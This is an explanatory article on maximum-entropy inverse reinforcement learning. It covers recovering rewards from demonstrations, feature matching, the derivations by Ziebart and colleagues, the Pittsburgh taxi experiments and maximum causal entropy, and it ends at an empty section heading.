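# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: recovering a demonstrator's reward and using it to train a learner in a new environment

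## What does it mean to infer a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what someone wants from what they do. They take a record of behaviour, such as a few thousand taxi trips, and return a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in each situation, so that the recorded behaviour scores well. Roboticists use reward functions to train machines on tasks that people can demonstrate but cannot easily write down. Economists use them to predict how people will respond when prices or laws change. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a widely used version, which assumes that the probability of a person behaving in a particular way increases exponentially with the reward it earns.

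Very different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and watching the person for longer in the same environment may never show which one is right. A machine trained on the wrong one can do well there but do something the person never wanted in a new environment.

### The forward problem and its inverse

Researchers describe a task such as driving home across a city as a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state, such as the stretch of road the car is on, and the driver picks an action, such as which way to go at the next junction. The dynamics, written $P$, give the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In driving, an action nearly always leads to the intended road, though the driver can miss an exit. Ziebart and colleagues modelled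 the roads around Pittsburgh this way, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions.

A reward function $r(s,a)$ attaches a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. For the commuter it might be minus the minutes spent on the segment, with a little more off for an awkward turn. (Some papers let the reward depend on the state alone.) A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward $t$ steps away shrinks by a factor of $\gamma^t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing, in general a probability for each action in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward that a driver who follows it can expect:

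$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as known and searches, usually by trial and error, for a policy with the highest value. This suits chess, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, but it suits household chores much less well. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that there is no obvious formula for how well an egg has been scrambled. Driving poses the same problem in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Abbeel and Ng (2004) could both drive competently, but neither was confident of being able to specify how much weight to give following distance relative to lane changes.

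The inverse problem starts with the behaviour of a demonstrator (many papers say "expert") in some environment. The task is to find a reward function for which that behaviour makes sense. In the simplest version of the problem, the environment's dynamics are known. If the aim is to build a working system, a second agent, the learner, then trains on a reward inferred this way.

### Why not copy the policy?

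The simplest way to use a record of driving is to imitate it. Behavioural cloning does this by fitting a mapping from states to actions with supervised learning, without using a reward.

A policy cloned from a commuter's driving may be all anyone needs on a usual evening. But if the bridge on the usual route closes, the policy still steers towards it, and it has no data for the detour, where the commuter never drove. Someone who knew what the commuter cares about, such as how many extra minutes they would drive to avoid a toll, could add the closure to the dynamics and solve for a new best route. A reward is therefore worth inferring because it can be optimised again when the environment changes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloned policy as tied to the dynamics it was trained in, while a reward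 can "in principle" transfer to unseen dynamics. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a practical example, in which drivers provide demonstrations on a closed test track for a car that will have to work on city streets.

Economists reached this conclusion separately. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect the problem to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique. Lucas argued that people's decision rules are optimal responses to their circumstances, so a government that changes the circumstances also changes the rules, and a model fitted to the old rules no longer predicts behaviour. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax had varied so little that past data could hardly show what lowering it would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences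 under the existing tax and computed how people with those preferences would trade cars under other rates. In their model, cutting the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol left most citizens better off, brought in more revenue from cars and lowered emissions. Copying car owners' existing behaviour could not have produced this result, because nobody had yet made decisions under the new taxes.

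Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criteria could have led to a given optimal policy, and solved some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, sought all the performance measures for which a given control law is optimal, so he already allowed for more than one answer. In economics, Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace old engines. Rust's method, an early example of what economists call structural estimation, guesses the parameters of the reward, solves the whole decision problem for that guess, checks how probable the solution makes the real choices, and adjusts the guess.

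Russell (1998) posed the problem for machine learning in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, and the first algorithms called inverse reinforcement learning appeared two years later. The two traditions developed different vocabularies, but *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a proof that their standard models are the same.

### Too many answers

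If every reward is zero, every policy has a value of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the commuter's. The all-zero reward is therefore consistent with any behaviour. This makes inferring a reward from behaviour an ill-posed problem, meaning that the data don't determine a single answer.

Excluding the zero reward does not help much, because any constant reward has the same defect. Another solution gives 1 whenever the driver does what the commuter did in that state and 0 otherwise. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but only restates the copied policy, so optimising it after the bridge has closed still favours the turn towards the bridge. Potential shaping, which adds to a reward the discounted change in some arbitrary score of the state, yields infinitely many more solutions.

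Several plausible rewards can also explain the same behaviour. Suppose the commuter crosses the bridge every evening, perhaps because it is the quickest way home or because the commuter likes looking at the river. Both explanations fit every recorded trip, and they predict different choices only when a traffic jam makes the bridge slow. More data from ordinary evenings would not distinguish them. Cao and colleagues stress that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about the optimal behaviour, so it is a separate problem from having too little data, and careful statistics will not resolve it.

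*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and proposes choosing the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Finding this reward is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, and the method rules out the all-zero reward wherever some other candidate separates the policies. The paper acknowledges that this choice is a heuristic, since nothing about the commuter implies that the true reward makes other routes look as bad as possible.

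### Matching features instead of finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng found a method that does not require identifying the demonstrator's true reward. They assumed that this reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, $r_E(s) = w^{*}\cdot\phi(s)$. In their driving example, the features include which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. The experimenter chooses the features, and only the weights $w^{*}$ are unknown.

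Because the reward is linear, the weights come out of the expectation, and the value of a policy splits into two parts:

$$V^{\pi} = w^{*}\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature along a trajectory. It says nothing about what anyone wants, and one can estimate it for the demonstrator, as $\mu_E$, simply by averaging over the recorded trajectories. Now suppose a learner's policy has feature expectations within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $\mu_E$. If the true weights have length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

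$$|\,w^{*}\cdot\mu(\pi) - w^{*}\cdot\mu_E\,| \;\le\; \|w^{*}\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon .$$

So the learner does as well as the demonstrator, to within $\varepsilon$, under the demonstrator's own reward, without anyone having to identify that reward. This holds even if the demonstrator is not optimal.

To get such a policy, their algorithm starts with a collection containing one arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy in the collection by the widest margin, trains a new policy to be optimal for those weights, and adds it to the collection. The algorithm stops when the widest margin falls below $\varepsilon$. The final learner is a mixture that draws one policy from the collection at random at the start of each trajectory and follows it to the end. The probabilities are chosen so that the mixture's average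 features are as close to $\mu_E$ as possible.

They tried this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with rewards in a few of its 64 square regions and moves that went astray 30% of the time. A handful of demonstrated trajectories brought the learner close to the demonstrator's score. A baseline that repeated the demonstrator's action in familiar states and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. The theory is much more pessimistic than the experiment. With $k$ features, the number of trajectories that suffices for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$ is

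$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

For 64 features, $\gamma = 0.99$, 95% confidence and a shortfall of one hundredth of the largest possible value, this loose, worst-case bound comes to about ten million.

In Abbeel and Ng's second experiment, one of them drove in a motorway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some of which involved hitting other cars. Judged by eye, the learner picked up every style. The weights behind the learned policies mostly look sensible too, except in the fifth style, where the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, hitting whatever was in the way. The weights for that learned policy put 0.8126 on being in the middle lane and a small positive number, 0.0094, on collisions. Read literally, this makes crashes slightly desirable, although the instructions for that style didn't say so. The imitation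 was unharmed, and Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

The method leaves two things open, and a small example shows both. Ignore discounting, and give the commuter three routes home: 10 miles of motorway, 6 miles of side streets, or a mixed route with 5 miles of motorway and 3 of side streets. The commuter always takes the mixed route. A learner that tosses a coin each evening between all motorway and all side streets averages 5 motorway miles and 3 street miles as well. Whatever a mile of each costs the commuter, the two do equally well on average, yet the learner never once drives the commuter's route. Many policies and mixtures of policies match the same features, and Ziebart and colleagues objected that feature matching gives no reason to prefer one of them. (Their own choice was the distribution over routes with maximum entropy, the one least committed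 to anything beyond the match.)

The guarantee also holds only in the environment where the features were matched. If roadworks lengthen the all-motorway route to 16 miles but leave the mixed route unchanged, and both drivers keep choosing routes as before, the learner will average 8 motorway miles to the commuter's 5, and the inequality will no longer give a useful guarantee. Matching features is a good way for a machine to do as well as a particular person in the same environment, but doing so in a different city requires the reward.

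### Three rewards to keep apart

Discussions of transfer easily go wrong because "reward" can refer to three different functions. The demonstrator's reward, $r_E$, is the unobserved function that the method assumes the demonstrator is pursuing. The recovered reward, $\hat r$, is the function that the inference returns. The training reward is the function that engineers actually optimise the learner's policy for.

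The learner is often trained directly on $\hat r$, the estimate of $r_E$, but the training reward can differ from $\hat r$. In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, each round produces new weights and trains a policy on them, so the final mixture of policies has no single training reward, and the guarantee covers only how the mixture scores on $r_E$. Engineers can also choose a different training reward deliberately, for instance by adding to $\hat r$ a penalty for speeding that the commuter never cared about.

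Keeping the three apart makes it possible to say what successful transfer would be. Villin and colleagues take the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward under the target dynamics $P$, written $\pi_P(\hat r)$, and measure how far it falls short by the demonstrator's reward:

$$V_P^{*}(r_E) - V_P^{\pi_P(\hat r)}(r_E)$$

The left-hand term is the best value any policy could achieve in the new environment. Values here include a bonus for randomness, which is part of the maximum-entropy model. The recovered reward gets a score of zero, the best possible, if it leads to the right behaviour there, even if its numerical values are very different from those of $r_E$. It can also score badly despite fitting the demonstrations perfectly.

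Both terms contain $r_E$, so an experimenter can compute this shortfall only if they wrote the demonstrator's reward. Abbeel and Ng could compute it for their learner on the grid because they had generated the rewards. For the driving styles, the demonstrator was human and the researchers had no true reward, so they compared features and watched the videos instead.

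## How does the maximum-entropy method recover a reward?

Many policies can match the demonstrator's expected feature counts. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the probability distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy among those that match. This is a constrained optimisation problem, and the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints are the weights of the recovered reward.

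### From matched features to exponential probabilities

We start with the case where each action has only one possible outcome, so choosing a sequence of actions means choosing a path. Let $\tau$ be a complete path, such as one drive home, and let $f(\tau)$ be its feature totals, such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns. The average of these totals over the recorded trips is $\tilde f$. We want to assign a probability $P(\tau)$ to every possible path so that the average feature totals under these probabilities equal $\tilde f$.

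Many distributions satisfy that requirement. To pick one, Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes put forward in 1957. It selects the distribution with the highest entropy, $-\sum P \log P$, among those consistent with the known facts. Entropy is zero when one path is certain and greatest when all paths are equally likely, so the rule spreads probability as evenly as the matched features allow. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a second justification, which treats prediction as a game against an adversary who chooses the true distribution from all those consistent with the data. The maximum-entropy forecast minimizes the largest expected log loss the adversary can cause, where log loss is the penalty for having given a low probability to what happened.

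Written out, the problem is

$$\max_{P}\; -\sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\tau} P(\tau) f(\tau) = \tilde f, \quad \sum_{\tau} P(\tau) = 1 .$$

Give each feature constraint a Lagrange multiplier, collect these in a vector $\theta$, and write $\nu$ for the multiplier on the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\tau) + \nu = 0 .$$

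Solving for $P(\tau)$, and choosing $\nu$ so that the probabilities add up to 1, yields

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau')} .$$

The quantity $\theta\cdot f(\tau)$ is a weighted sum of feature totals, the form Abbeel and Ng assumed for the total reward of a path. So $\theta$ holds the weights of the recovered reward $\hat r$. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by $e$, about 2.7.

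One could also start from the other end, by assuming the exponential formula and asking which weights make the recorded trips most probable. The average log-likelihood of the trips and its gradient are

$$L(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(\theta), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_{\tau} P(\tau\mid\theta) f(\tau) .$$

The gradient is the observed features minus the expected features under the model. It is zero exactly where the two match, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy have the same solution. The function $L$ is also concave, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a local maximum lower than the global one.

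This disposes of the all-zero reward, which in the exponential model makes all paths equally likely. The recorded trips will usually contradict that.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three routes home, with 0, 1 and 2 turns, and the number of turns is the only feature. The recorded trips average 0.5 turns. Writing $x = e^{\theta}$, the routes have probabilities proportional to $1$, $x$ and $x^2$, and matching the average requires

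$$\frac{x + 2x^2}{1 + x + x^2} = 0.5, \quad\text{or}\quad 3x^2 + x - 1 = 0 .$$

The positive root is $x = 0.434$, so $\theta = -0.834$ and the probabilities are 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. Each extra turn cuts a route's probability by more than half. Other distributions also match the average of 0.5. For example, the driver might make no turns on three-quarters of trips and two turns on the rest. But that would give the one-turn route zero probability, which the average doesn't justify.

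A computer would find $\theta$ by gradient ascent. At $\theta = 0$ each route has probability 1/3, the expected number of turns is 1, and the gradient is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. The gradient is negative because the expected number of turns is higher than the demonstrated average of 0.5, so the weight on turns goes down. With a step size of 1, $\theta$ becomes −0.5 and the expected number of turns falls to 0.68. The next step takes $\theta$ to −0.68 and the expected number to 0.58, and the steps shrink as $\theta$ approaches −0.834.

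The size of the weight reflects both how much a driver dislikes turns and how carefully the driver chooses routes, and the model can't separate the two. For example, a driver who averaged 0.1 turns over the same three routes would get a weight of about −2.38. That driver may dislike turns more, or may dislike them just as much and make fewer careless choices.

If no recorded trip contains a turn, the likelihood keeps rising as $\theta$ falls towards minus infinity, so no finite $\theta$ maximizes it. Ten trips without a turn are weak evidence that the driver would never make one. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for uncertainty in the observed averages amounts to penalizing the absolute size of the weights, which keeps them finite. The error in the estimated averages grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so a long list of features requires little extra data.

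The result also depends on which features the experimenter chose. The commuter in the earlier example always takes the mixed route, whose motorway and side-street mileages are exactly halfway between those of the all-motorway and all-side-street routes. The maximum-entropy distribution that matches these mileages gives each route a probability of one third, and a reward of zero produces it. The method infers no preference, even though the commuter always makes the same choice, because no weighted sum of the two mileages can rank the mixed route above both of the others. Explaining the choice would require another feature, such as whether the route passes the river.

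### Counting paths without listing them

The gradient requires the expected features under the current weights, which are a sum over all paths. With three exits at each of 30 junctions, there are about 200 trillion paths. Ziebart and colleagues use an algorithm that avoids listing them by making two passes over the states, much as standard algorithms do for sequence models in language processing.

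The backward pass starts at the end of the trip, where it sets $Z = 1$, and works towards the beginning:

$$Z_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, e^{\hat r(s)}\, Z_{s'}, \qquad Z_s = \sum_a Z_{s,a} .$$

When outcomes are certain, $Z_s$ is the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over every way of continuing from $s$. The probability of action $a$ is the share of this sum that comes from continuations starting with $a$, $\pi(a\mid s) = Z_{s,a}/Z_s$.

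The forward pass then follows this policy from the start. If $D_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at time $t$,

$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a) .$$

Adding up $D_t(s)$ over time gives the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's features by its expected visits and summing over states gives the expected features. The algorithm subtracts these from $\tilde f$, moves $\theta$ in the direction of the difference, and repeats the calculation with the new weights. The work per pass grows linearly with the length of the trip, whereas the number of paths grows exponentially.

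### Choosing a route or choosing a turn

Ziebart and colleagues use a small map to illustrate a distinctive feature of their model, which is that paths with equal reward are equally probable. Three such paths lead from A to B. At A, the driver can take path 3 or a road that later forks into paths 1 and 2. The common reward cancels, so the values below omit it. In the backward pass, $Z$ is 1 at B and 2 at the fork, because two paths lead on from there. At A, path 3 contributes 1 and the road to the fork contributes 2. The driver therefore takes the road to the fork with probability 2/3, and each path has probability 1/3.

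Earlier probabilistic methods, published in 2007 by Ramachandran and Amir and by Neu and Szepesvári, assigned probabilities one action at a time, in proportion to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$. Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards. The best path along each road out of A has the same reward, so each road gets probability 1/2. Path 3 gets 50%, and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. On the return trip the forks come in different places, so the percentages change, even though the paths and their rewards are the same.

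Researchers call this label bias. The action-by-action model compares a path only with the alternatives at each fork, so paths through parts of the map with many forks lose probability at every one. This can reverse the order of preference. If the reward of path 1 rises by 0.4, the action-by-action model gives path 1 a probability of 0.36 and path 3 a probability of 0.40, even though path 3 now has the lower reward. The maximum-entropy model gives a probability of 0.43 to path 1 and 0.29 to each of the other two.

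Treating paths equally can also give odd results. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small park they pass, most drivers would think of them as one route, and the maximum-entropy model gives that route two-thirds of the trips. We can't use maximum entropy to determine whether people compare whole routes or decide at each junction, which is an empirical question. The path model does have a clear computational advantage, because fitting the action-by-action model is a non-convex problem, in which an optimiser can stop at weights that are only locally best.

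### The Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering 12 weeks, over 3,000 hours of driving and more than 100,000 miles. They fitted the traces to the road map and cut them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded the roughly 30% that were too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the remainder and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

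Each path had 22 features: miles by type of road, by speed and by number of lanes, and counts of five kinds of movement at junctions, from straight on to hard right. Each trip had its own decision problem, because its destination was treated as a state in which no more penalties accrue, but all the trips shared one set of weights. To save time, the researchers compared each recorded path with a limited class of reasonably good paths rather than every possible path.

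The test gave each model the start and end of a trip and compared its predicted route with the real one. One baseline chose the route with the shortest expected travel time. Another, maximum-margin planning, seeks weights that make the demonstrated route score better than the alternatives by a clear margin. The researchers used the action-by-action model in two ways, predicting either its most likely path or the path with the lowest total learned cost.

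| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the real path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action by action, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. In predicting a single route, though, it beat the best action-by-action result by about one percentage point. Most of the gain over fastest-route prediction came from learning the drivers' preferences, whichever of these methods was used. The maximum-entropy model's advantage was clearer in the probabilities it gave to the real paths, which were typically about 2.9 times those given by the action-by-action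 model, a gap of 1.06 in log probability.

The learned weights were interpretable because the researchers could convert them into seconds of driving. For instance, each additional road segment added a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds, which discouraged routes made up of many short roads. The individual weights are less reliable than the predictions, because every mile counts once under road type and once under speed. Adding a penalty to every road type and subtracting the same penalty from every speed band therefore leaves every route's total unchanged.

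In a follow-up, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues included time of day, accidents, roadworks and congestion among the features. They report that the model matched 82.6% of the distance, against 72.5% for travel time. Learning what drivers trade off also worked much better here than Markov models, which predict the next turn from how often drivers made it in the past and matched only about 62%. Because the model gives every path a probability, the researchers could also apply Bayes' rule to a half-finished trip to estimate where the driver was heading.

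The experiments tested how well the learned weights predict driving in the city where the drivers were observed, but not in another city. Nobody knows the taxi drivers' true rewards, so the learned costs could not be compared with them.

### When luck counts as choice

On the Pittsburgh map, an action always led to the intended road. In many other problems, outcomes are partly random, which causes difficulties for the 2008 model.

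Ziebart and colleagues treated chance as if someone had rolled all the dice in advance. Once there is a fixed outcome for every action in every state, the problem is deterministic again and the exponential formula applies. One can then average over all the possible rolls. Computing that average is generally intractable, so they assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the normaliser $Z$ is the same for every roll. This leaves

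$$P(\tau\mid\theta) \approx \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) .$$

The formula weights each path by its reward and by how likely the dynamics make it, which can give wrong predictions when outcomes are random. Suppose someone can take a safe reward of 1 or a fair gamble on +3 or −3. The safe path has weight $e^{1} = 2.72$, and the two gambling paths together have weight $\tfrac12 e^{3} + \tfrac12 e^{-3} = 10.07$. The model predicts that the person will gamble with probability $10.07/(10.07+2.72) = 0.79$, although the gamble is worth zero on average. It also predicts that 99.8% of those gambles will win, although a fair gamble wins only half the time.

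Averaging properly over the random outcomes helps, but not enough. The exponential formula gives the gamble a probability of 0.88 if the coin will come up a win and 0.02 if it will come up a loss. The average is 0.45, which still describes a person who can see the coin before choosing. A person who can't see it has to compare 1 with the gamble's expected value of 0, so the exponential rule gives the gamble a probability of $e^0/(e^0+e^1) = 0.27$.

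*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) explains that, under the older model, an agent can in effect choose the outcome it wants if the logarithm of that outcome's probability is added to its reward. Winning the gamble adds $\log\tfrac12 = -0.69$, so the gamble counts as worth about 2.31. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, makes the same point about the recursion behind the formula, in which a single very good outcome can dominate several likelier bad ones, so the resulting policy seeks out risk.

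In inverse reinforcement learning, the same error makes the path model overestimate the safe option. Suppose we know the gamble's payoffs and want to infer the value of the safe option from a person who gambles 27% of the time. The correct calculation gives 1. Because the path model overrates the gamble, it can match the person's choices only by giving the safe option a value of 3.31, which is more than the best possible prize. A learner trained on this reward would pass up the gamble even if it were certain to win.

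In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) derive the path formula as the distribution closest to the environment's own dynamics, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, among all those that match the features. The closest distribution need not equal those dynamics, so it can give chance outcomes different probabilities from the environment's when that helps match the features.

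They also prove that the two-pass algorithm of 2008 does not compute the path model's expected features correctly when outcomes are random. Their counterexample is a world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The forward pass gives all states the same number of visits, whatever the reward. That is correct for a real agent, but under the path formula, high-reward states should be visited more often. The backward pass uses transition probabilities skewed towards high-reward states, while the forward pass uses the true probabilities, so the gradient that combines them is wrong for the path model.

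Snoswell and colleagues supply an exact algorithm for the path model. They compared it with the 2008 algorithm and a revised version from 2010 on FrozenLake, a standard test problem with 16 states in which an agent crosses ice and often slips. They measured how much value an agent loses, summed over all states, by optimising the recovered reward instead of the true one. With 50 demonstrations, the loss was 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for the 2010 version.

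Some loss remained with exact computation. Even an optimal agent reaches the goal in only about 82% of attempts on this ice, and the loss fell to zero when the researchers kept only the successful demonstrations. This is the expected result for a model that treats an unlucky slip as partly deliberate.

The same researchers tried both algorithms on taxi trips in Porto, Portugal, where the older one did far worse than predicting the shortest route. A likely cause is that the older algorithm assumes trips of equal length, while the Porto trips ranged from 5 road segments to several hundred. Chance can't explain the failure, because the road model was deterministic. The good Pittsburgh results came from comparing a limited class of sensible paths, so they don't show that every implementation of the published algorithm works well.

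### Maximum causal entropy

The remedy that most later work adopted is to hold the dynamics fixed and let only the policy vary. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey replaced the entropy of paths with causal entropy, which measures only the randomness in the agent's own choices. With a discount factor, it is

$$H(A\,\|\,S) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big] .$$

"Causal" means each action depends only on what the agent could know at the time. Ordinary conditional entropy conditions every action on the whole sequence of states, including later ones.

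Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a path is the sum of its causal entropy and the entropy of the state transitions. Maximising the total therefore rewards an agent for going where the environment is unpredictable. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the transition term "bonus entropy", and causal entropy excludes it. In the derivation by Snoswell and colleagues, if a path distribution must match the true dynamics exactly, its divergence from them (without discounting) is minus the causal entropy. Their model and the causal model then have the same objective, but only the causal model keeps the transition probabilities fixed.

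The new problem is to maximise causal entropy over policies while matching the demonstrator's feature expectations. The multipliers again act as reward weights. For any fixed weights, the policy has to maximise expected reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big] .$$

A policy that does so is soft-optimal. The temperature $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus, and the derivation above corresponds to $\lambda = 1$.

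To find this policy, start with a single decision. Suppose action $a$ is worth $Q(a)$ in total, including everything that follows. The agent chooses probabilities $\pi(a)$ to maximise $\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) - \lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier to keep the total at 1, makes $\log\pi(a)$ equal to $Q(a)/\lambda$ plus a constant, so $\pi(a)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. Putting these probabilities back into the objective gives its maximum, $\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. Applying the same step at every state produces the soft Bellman equations:

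$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

$$V(s) = \lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda} .$$

The ordinary Bellman equations of reinforcement learning have $\max_a Q(s,a)$ in place of the logarithm. The soft version is at least as large as the maximum, and it grows with the number of good actions. A state with two actions worth 1 each has the value $1 + \lambda\log 2$, because the agent earns a bonus for choosing between them at random.

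If the number of steps is fixed, one can solve the equations by working backwards from the last step. If it is unlimited, repeated substitution converges to a unique solution as long as $\gamma$ is below 1.

As Cao and colleagues point out, a soft-optimal agent takes every action with some positive probability, so no mistake in the demonstrations is impossible under the model. Lowering the temperature $\lambda$ makes the agent choose the best action more often. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the agent chooses the better one with probability 0.73 at $\lambda = 1$ and above 0.9999 at $\lambda = 0.1$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the policy becomes an ordinary optimal one. Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same number leaves the policy unchanged, so researchers can set $\lambda$ to 1 and let the size of the reward reflect how consistent the demonstrator is.

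When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, the causal model is the same as the path model, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes. This is because, when we multiply the action probabilities along a path at $\lambda = 1$, each intermediate $V$ appears once with each sign and cancels, leaving $e^{\text{total reward} - V(s_0)}$. The soft value is the logarithm of the $Z$ in the backward pass. Through it, $Q$ includes every continuation, while the 2007 models used only the best one, so this policy avoids label bias even though it sets probabilities one action at a time.

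Once outcomes are random, the two models differ in how they treat the next state:

$$\text{path model: } \log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')} \qquad\qquad \text{causal model: } \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The path model's term is larger than the causal model's whenever the possible next states differ in value. For the gamble on ±3, it is 2.31 in the path model and 0 in the causal model. For a gamble on ±0.3, the path model's term would be only 0.04, so the older formula causes little error when the possible next states are close in value.

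### Fitting and testing the causal model

Fitting the causal model takes the same steps as before. Each iteration solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, runs the resulting policy forward through the true dynamics to get its expected features, and adds a multiple of the observed minus expected features to the weights. Gleave and Toyer show that this is again maximum likelihood, provided that the outcomes in the demonstrations occur about as often as the dynamics imply. This condition can fail when there are few demonstrations, because the demonstrator may have been lucky.

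The likelihood view also allows a more flexible function, such as a neural network, to replace the weighted sum of features. The argument from matched features then no longer applies, although Gleave and Toyer say the method still seems to work well in practice.

The fitted soft-optimal policy matches the demonstrator's features, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to it. The 2010 paper also shows that, among forecasts that use only information available at the time, the maximum-causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss over all behaviour consistent with the observed features.

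Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the method on a simulated helicopter. They generated five flawed demonstrations of hovering by adding noise to a good controller's actions. Maximum-margin planning did badly, because no reward makes such flawed flying optimal. The causal model recovered a reward, and the controller that was optimal for it flew at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better, under the true cost function. In this case it makes sense to optimise the recovered reward without the bonus for randomness, since the demonstrator's noise was not worth copying.

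Another experiment compared the causal model with the path model. Three agents chased or avoided one another on a four-by-four grid, where their attempts to move succeeded with probabilities between 0.2 and 1. Each model learned from five sequences of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth. The causal model predicted better across the agents and settings. The agents' actions were each optimal for a planning horizon drawn at random, rather than soft-optimal, so the researchers had not built the causal model's assumptions into the data. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) extended the applications to people walking indoors.

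The method is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for example, applies it to models of very large populations of interacting agents. But in its basic form, the method must solve the whole decision problem again each time it updates the weights, which requires knowing the dynamics and computing a value for every state. This is easy for the 16 states of FrozenLake but impractical for a robot that sees through a camera.

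## How is a reward recovered when the environment is large or its dynamics unknown?

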